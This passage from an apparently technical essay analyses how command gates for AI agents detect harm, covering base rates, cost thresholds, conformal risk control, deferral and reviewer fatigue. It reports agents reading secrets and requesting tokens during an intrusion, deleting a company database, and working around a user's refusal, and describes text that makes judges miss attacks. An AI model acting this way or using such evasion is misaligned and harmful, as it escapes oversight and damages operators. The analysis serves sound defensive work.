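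The alerts also differ from the commands that reach a gate, because a sensor had already found something suspicious in each alert. The published accuracy figures imply that about 61% of the 1,000 sampled alerts were malicious, whereas almost none of an agent's ordinary commands are.

### What a command touches

Liu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time from the version of CARE without the language model to measure how much each kind contributed.

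| Evidence removed | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| Structure | 73.2% |
| Known patterns | 60.9% |
| Paths | 52.7% |
| Program | 42.3% |

Knowing the program and the files it would affect mattered most, even though CARE had to infer both from the text, and the command's structure mattered least. Jing's sandbox acts when a process tries to change something, regardless of how the command was written, and it cut permitted attacks by three quarters.

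Elastic also recommends emphasizing outcomes in its detection rules for the Hugging Face intrusion. It separates the mechanics of an attack, such as installing packages or encoding a file, from outcomes, such as collecting credentials, using them from an unusual place, or contacting an unfamiliar destination. Operators can relax a rule about mechanics on machines where the activity is normal, but Elastic argues that they should keep the outcome rules on even when the process belongs to an approved agent.

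The advice fits what happened at Hugging Face. The agents kept changing how they sent commands and packaged data, so a rule that matched the text of commands would have needed constant revision. They also read cluster secrets and requested new access tokens, and Elastic has rules that detect both from the records Kubernetes keeps, regardless of how the agent phrased its command.

Elastic, which sells the product that contains the rules, publishes no detection or false-alarm rates for them and doesn't claim that they cover everything the agents tried. Its demonstration used invented data based on public reports. CARE and Jing's sandbox therefore support the argument for outcome rules better than Elastic's own evidence does.

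Some of the rules would also need changes before they could serve as a gate for agents. One rule flags a server program that starts a shell. That makes sense for software that converts datasets, but a coding agent may start a shell for every command. If a rule only raises an alarm when a process reads credentials, the alarm would come too late, so the operating system would have to refuse to open the file.

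### One harmful command in 10,000

Even a very accurate gate makes many mistakes when harmful commands are rare. In 1999, Stefan Axelsson showed that this base-rate problem limits intrusion detection, and it limits gates in the same way.

Suppose agents run a million commands and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful commands and 999,900 harmless ones. A gate with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-block rate makes 99 catches and one false allow. It also makes 9,999 false blocks. The probability that a stopped command is harmful is

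P(harmful | stopped) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098,

or slightly less than 1%.

At the median pace of the agents on the Harvard cluster, 100 agents working continuously would run a million commands in about two days. The gate would wrongly stop a command every 17 seconds. A person reviewing each stop would look at about 102 commands for each harmful one, and would probably soon start approving them without much thought.

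The next table applies measured rates to the same million commands.

| Gate and test | Catches | False allows | False blocks | Stops per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gate, 99% and 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 102 |
| CARE, main test | 76 | 24 | about 9,100 | about 120 |
| AgentTrust, 300 situations | 95 | 5 | about 23,000 | about 240 |
| CARE, misused Unix programs | 59 | 41 | about 130,000 | about 2,200 |

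The AgentTrust row counts warnings on harmless actions as false blocks, which makes it look somewhat worse.

Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for the same gate but assume that one command in 100 is harmful. CARE then catches 76 harmful commands for every 90 false blocks, so nearly half of its stops are correct. Nobody knows the true share of harmful commands for agents in ordinary use, and it must vary widely between a company whose agents read email from strangers and one whose agents only run tests.

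In the example, the hypothetical gate would need a false-block rate of about one in 10,000 for half of its stops to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take a test of about 30,000 harmless commands with no false blocks, because a gate that makes no mistakes on n harmless commands could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. CARE's main test had 329 harmless commands and found three false blocks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or 3,000 to 26,000 false blocks per million harmless commands.

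The burden in practice might be lighter if the mistakes are repetitive. The three safe commands that CARE's language model released all copied files to another server, and a company that does this every day could make one exception for it. But the exception would have to specify the server, because copying files to another machine can also leak data.

### Weaknesses of the test data

Most of the attacks in these tests were staged. The largest source of CARE's dangerous commands is Atomic Red Team, a library of short tests that each imitate one ATT&CK technique. Such commands can contain clues that a real attack would not. In one example from Liu and colleagues, only the program score indicated danger, and the language model correctly recognised an attempt at persistence. But the command included a folder name from Atomic Red Team and the ATT&CK number for that technique, so the model may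 have relied on those labels. Some of AgentTrust's situations similarly use web addresses such as attacker.com. Yang excluded the four rules that match such addresses from the main result. Accuracy was 97.0% when they were included.

Atomic Red Team imitates intruders, so CARE's detection rate also gives little indication of how many agents' mistakes CARE would catch. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, sent an ordinary request to the company's own cloud provider.

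The tests mostly presented one command at a time. AgentTrust has a component that checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. Turning this component off changed none of the results, because its tests presented each action separately and cleared the history in between. Liu and colleagues leave sequences out of CARE's scope. Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs included earlier actions, but it used an old model. The intrusion at Hugging Face consisted of thousands of actions, and we can't tell from these tests at which one a gate would have intervened.

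The harmless commands are unrepresentative too. CARE's come mainly from a collection older than today's coding agents. Agents on the Harvard cluster issued commands about 20 times as fast as people, and ServiceNow's agents did almost everything by sending web requests. A gate tested on commands from 2018 could easily have a different false-block rate on commands like these. Records like those from the Harvard cluster would make a better baseline, but someone would first have to establish which commands were harmful.

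Measuring how well the features separate harmful commands from harmless ones is difficult once a gate is in use, because nobody learns what a stopped command would have done. If CARE stops a harmless copy to another server, the log records the stop but not that the copy was harmless. An operator who then trains the gate on its own log, treating every stop as correct, will train it to repeat the mistake.

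Running stopped commands in an isolated container shows what some of them would have done. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 151 of the 600 attack commands failed even without a gate, so stopping them prevented nothing. Jing found that 11 of the 94 commands sent to the real sandbox ran without effect and another 10 couldn't run. But a command that fails in a container might still do damage on a production server.

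The outcome of a command that a gate allows can also be unknown, because a stolen credential leaves no visible damage. CrowdStrike could measure the fall from 98.0% to 90.8% only because analysts had labelled the alerts in the test week. If the company closes such alerts automatically, it will detect another fall only if analysts keep labelling a random sample of them.

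## How should a gate decide when the evidence is incomplete?

In the backup example, 1% of the executions with the same features were thefts. Whether that is too high depends on how much harm allowing a theft would do compared with blocking a legitimate execution.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, B the cost of a false block and H the cost of a false allow. Allowing the command has an expected cost of pH, because the company loses H if the command is harmful and nothing otherwise. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Stopping is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

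p > B / (B + H).

If a theft does 99 times as much harm as a blocked backup, the threshold is exactly 1%, and allowing all 1,000 executions does as much harm as blocking them all. If a theft does more harm than that, the company should block all 1,000, including the 990 real backups, unless it can find out more.

The gap between the two losses can be much larger. Suppose a false block wastes one minute of a developer's time, and a false allow destroys a database that would take 100,000 minutes (about ten months of full-time work) to rebuild. With B = 1 and H = 100,000, the gate should stop any command whose probability of harm is above about 1 in 100,000. H should also include other people's losses, such as those of PocketOS's customers.

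This formula assumes that the gate's decision has no effect on what the agent does next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives a more general rule. Let G be the future cost to expect after stopping the command, minus the future cost to expect after allowing it. With the costs above, the gate should stop the command when

p ≥ (B + G) / (B + H).

If the agent tends to respond to a refusal by trying something riskier, G is positive and the threshold rises. If one refusal usually makes it drop a bad plan, G is negative and the threshold falls. An operator can't estimate G from recordings made without a gate, because they don't show how the agent responds to a refusal. Ray proves this with two invented systems that behave identically until a gate blocks something.

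### Why 300,000 harmless commands?

An operator who adopts the threshold of 1 in 100,000 needs evidence that the allowed commands fall below it. Suppose the operator checks n allowed commands and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence, which is approximately

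p = 3/n.

If an operator reviews n randomly sampled commands and finds none harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful commands is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator has to review about 300,000 commands and find none harmful, or about 474,000 if one is harmful.

Collecting the commands is easy, since one agent working at the median pace on the Harvard cluster would run 300,000 in two months. Labelling them is harder, because it would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each, and some labels would still be wrong.

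The test also measures only an average. Suppose 100 of the 300,000 commands copy files to an unfamiliar server, and 1% of such copies are harmful. There is a 37% chance that none of these 100 is harmful. The whole batch could then pass, even though such copies are harmful 1,000 times as often as the threshold allows. Operators should therefore test risky kinds of command separately, although these kinds have the fewest examples.

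### Small risks over many commands

If each command independently has a probability r of being a false allow, the chance of at least one in N commands is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

For r = 1 in 10,000, the chance grows as follows.

| Commands | Chance of at least one false allow |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

An agent on the Harvard cluster would reach 10,000 commands in about two days. To keep the chance at 1% over that many commands, r would have to be about 1 in a million.

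A gate's mistakes are rarely independent. If it wrongly allows a command once, it will probably allow the same command again, so false allows tend to cluster. For a given r, clustering lowers the chance of at least one false allow, but when false allows do occur, there are more of them on average. Whether or not the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one can't exceed N × r.

The cost threshold applies to each command separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent runs 10,000 commands that each have just under a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%. Allowing the commands still costs less on average than stopping them all, and a large company might reasonably accept that risk. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost its database should also cap the total risk.

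### Conformal risk control

Many gates, including CARE, produce a score that isn't a probability. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold on any such score.

Suppose an operator has 99 harmful commands and wants the gate to miss at most 5% of harmful commands in future.

1. The operator scores all 99 commands and sorts them from lowest to highest.
2. The operator multiplies the target by 99 + 1, which gives 5.
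3. The gate then stops every command that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example.

If the next harmful command comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other scores. The gate misses the command only if its score falls in the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is 5%. If the multiplication in step 2 gives less than 1, there aren't enough examples to set a threshold, and the gate has to stop every command.

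Ray applies this method to an episode, meaning one task with up to T steps, and gives two guarantees. Both keep the chance that an episode contains a false allow at or below a target δ.

For the per-step guarantee, the operator divides the target δ by the number of steps T and calibrates the gate on individual harmful commands. For a 1% target over 200 steps, the gate may miss at most 1 in 20,000 harmful commands. If n is the number of harmful commands used for calibration, (n + 1)/20,000 must be at least 1, so the operator needs at least 19,999 of them.

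The whole-episode guarantee treats each episode as one example and counts it as a failure if any harmful step in it scores below the threshold, so the target no longer has to be divided by 200. With n episodes, (n + 1) × 0.01 must be at least 1, so 99 episodes are enough.

| | Per-step guarantee | Whole-episode guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator labels | Harmful commands | Every step of complete episodes |
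| Minimum for 1% over 200 steps | 19,999 harmful commands | 99 episodes, or up to 19,800 steps |
| What has to resemble the examples | Future harmful commands | Future episodes |

The number of labels is similar, but most of the steps in the 99 episodes can be harmless, and harmless steps are much easier to find. CARE's main test had only 220 dangerous commands. With that many examples, unless the gate stops everything, the strictest per-step guarantee would ensure only that at most about 90% of 200-step episodes contain a false allow.

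The per-step guarantee is demanding partly because its proof covers the case where every step is harmful. If the operator knew that episodes contain at most one harmful step on average, the same argument would require only 99 harmful commands.

With the minimum of 99 episodes, the threshold can't be higher than the lowest score of any harmful step in them, so one well-disguised command could force the gate to stop nearly everything. If the 99 episodes contain no harm, the method allows everything, even though the true rate of harmful episodes could still be about 3% by the rule of three. The 1% guarantee still holds because it is an average over all the sets of episodes the operator might have collected. An operator who wants 95% confidence in one particular gate would need about 300 episodes without a false allow.

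Ray tried the method on 23 AI judges, which scored 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a 5% target, there were too few malicious examples, so every judge's threshold stopped every instruction. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the malicious instructions but stopped 78% of the ordinary ones. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10% target, a small model stopped 58% of the harmless calls, while a larger model with better scores stopped only 3%.

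### When the future stops resembling the past

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the future ones could swap places without changing the odds. This assumption can fail if the operator switches to a new model or connects a new tool, or if the labelled attacks come from a library that imitates human intruders. CrowdStrike's threshold for closing alerts became less reliable within weeks.

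Agents can break the assumption by reacting to the gate. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes with planted attacks, first without a gate and then with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls stopped | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but few operators would accept its drawbacks. The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance. In another 389 paired episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that refusing a call can lead the agent to act differently, and another attack then succeeds. Some of the 22 may instead be random variation, because the model didn't behave identically on every run.

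Attackers deliberately break the assumption because they can choose their methods after learning what the gate lets through. Ray found that adding text to a judge's input raised the share of attacks it missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η at each step, the guarantee weakens from δ to δ + Tη over T steps. With 200 steps, an increase of half a percentage point per step adds 1 to the bound, which makes the guarantee worthless.

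A gate can enforce some rules exactly, without statistics. For example, it can enforce a spending limit by keeping a running total, which persuasive text can't change. Ray proves that this works only for rules where a violation becomes definite at a particular step. A gate can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed, because it has to allow the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. Operators should use exact rules where they can and calibrated scores for the rest.

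### A working example on phones

Phone agents tap and type instead of running shell commands, but they can also send money or share private files by mistake. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between such an agent and the phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and conformal risk control sets the highest score the gate will allow. A second model reviews any action that scores higher and decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

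Given n labelled steps and a target α, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(harmful steps allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,075 steps and a 5% target, the method gave a threshold of 0.952. At that threshold, the gate allowed 90% of the steps, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and allowed. Feng and colleagues call the steps both a calibration pool and a holdout set, so these rates may have been measured on the same data used to set the threshold.

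They consider this threshold better than a fixed one of 0.9 because it stays within the target and interrupts the agent less. But the published percentages imply that raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 allowed ten more steps, six of them harmful. By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile only if a false block is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false allow. The method keeps harm within the target, but an operator still has to decide whether fewer interruptions justify the extra harm.

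The guarantee limits the share of all steps that are both harmful and allowed, so it is weak when harm is rare. If one shell command in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything meets a 5% target. A useful target would have to be much lower than the rate of harm. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires at least 99,999 labelled steps.

When Feng and colleagues included the second model's decisions, 5.67% of steps were harmful and executed, which is over the 5% target. The second model had apparently released some steps that the first had stopped, and judging by the percentages, most of those were harmful. The calibration covered only the first model's threshold. An operator who adds a reviewer who can release commands should calibrate the whole system.

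Results on the researchers' own benchmark were mixed. In 150 harmful tasks, 4.37% of the gated agent's steps were harmful and executed, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an unprotected phone agent. Feng and colleagues report that "goal achievement" rose from 44.4% to 79.8%, but they define it as the share of steps executed, so it doesn't show that the agent finished more tasks. The best result came from 150 harmless tasks, where the gate sent only 0.42% of steps to the second model.

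### Allow, stop, defer or ask

A gate can also defer an action, holding it until the gate has more context. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a gate that can allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask a person, or defer it. For example, the gate might defer when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, which could be legitimate work or the start of an intrusion.

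Under the specification, the gate has to defer an action in three situations:

- A rule depends on information that the session doesn't contain yet.
- Two rules of equal priority conflict.
- The gate's confidence is below a level that the operator has set, if the gate calculates one.

The gate denies a deferred action if nothing resolves the uncertainty in time. Until then, actions that depend on it also wait, while unrelated ones should continue. Once too many actions are waiting, the gate denies any further ones.

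Deferring is useful when the missing information could move the probability across the threshold. In the backup example, that information was the company's schedule. Suppose blocking a backup does 1 unit of harm and a theft does 500, so the threshold is about 0.2%. The next table compares the gate's options for the 990 backups and 10 thefts. It leaves out delays and the reviewer's time, and assumes the reviewer approves every backup and catches 80% of thefts.

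| Gate's response | Backups stopped | Thefts allowed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Stop everything | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Ask the reviewer about everything | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Check the schedule, and stop the 19 executions with no backup due | 10 | 1 | 510 |
| Check the schedule, and ask the reviewer about those 19 | 0 | 2.8 on average | 1,400 |

Checking the schedule reduces the loss by 480 compared with stopping everything, so it is worthwhile if the average delay does less than about half the harm of a blocked backup. Asking a reviewer can do more harm than stopping the command, as it does for the 19 suspicious executions. Nearly half of them are thefts, and a reviewer who mistakenly approves even one in five of those thefts does far more damage than blocking ten backups would.

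Modifying a command can lower H when the gate can't improve its estimate of p. For instance, a gate could replace a deletion with a move to a folder that the agent can't empty.

AARM specifies what a gate should do but includes no test results showing how well the approach works. Errico lists approval and deferral fatigue as an open problem.

### How much can a person review?

A person is most useful to a gate when they have information that the gate lacks, such as whether they ordered the backup. But a reviewer who spends a minute on each question can answer only 480 in an eight-hour day. If 100 agents worked around the clock at the pace of those on the Harvard cluster, that would cover fewer than one in 1,000 of their daily commands.

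Some users respond by turning off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom report a prompt that worked.

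*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust. A gate that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to allow commands that nobody had carefully considered. Refusals can also leave users uncertain. One participant refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

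The numerical evidence on fatigue comes mostly from simulations. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions by coding agents, and finds that more oversight helps up to a point and then becomes counterproductive. AI models stood in for the human reviewers, and they agreed only moderately about the risks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also assumes how fast people tire, and its best policy for asking questions changes with that assumption. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Fatigue is surely real, but an operator can't use either simulation to determine how many questions a day are too many.

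*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that users' only alternative to frequent prompts is often an AI reviewer they can barely control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies one approach said to offer both low fatigue and high security, adapting the screening to each action's risk, but finds no product that uses it. Most prompts still show the raw command on a single line.

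Attackers can also wear a reviewer down with repeated requests, so a gate should limit them and lock out an agent after several refusals.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. An operator could replace the 80% assumed above with the rate measured for its own reviewers, and might find that the gate should block more commands without asking a reviewer.

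### A different threshold for commands that can be undone

Reversibility affects the threshold through H. If the operator can repair the damage with probability u at a cost of R, and otherwise suffers a permanent loss of L, then

H = uR + (1 − u)L.

Suppose a false block costs 1, a repair costs 10 and a permanent loss costs 100,000. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Chance that the repair works | H | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds | Harmless examples needed to support allowing |
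|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9% | About 33 |
| 99% | About 1,010 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

An operator can therefore collect enough evidence for a fully restorable command in an afternoon, but may never collect enough for a destructive one. H is about 100 times higher with a backup that fails once in 100 attempts than with a perfect one, so testing backups may help a gate more than improving its model.

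*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate would always deny some actions, allow the low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action, and asking for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. This would help reviewers focus on the commands with the highest H.

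H also depends on what happened earlier. Deleting a log does much more harm if the operator needs it to repair earlier changes, so the gate should then use a lower threshold for that command. Waiting periods such as Railway's can reduce H.

If a gate treats a deletion as fully restorable when no copy exists, it will use a threshold of 9% instead of 1 in 100,000, which is about 9,000 times too high. Sufi's review of the draft registry suggested that reversibility labels can easily be wrong, so an operator should test the copy by restoring something from it before letting the gate use the higher threshold.
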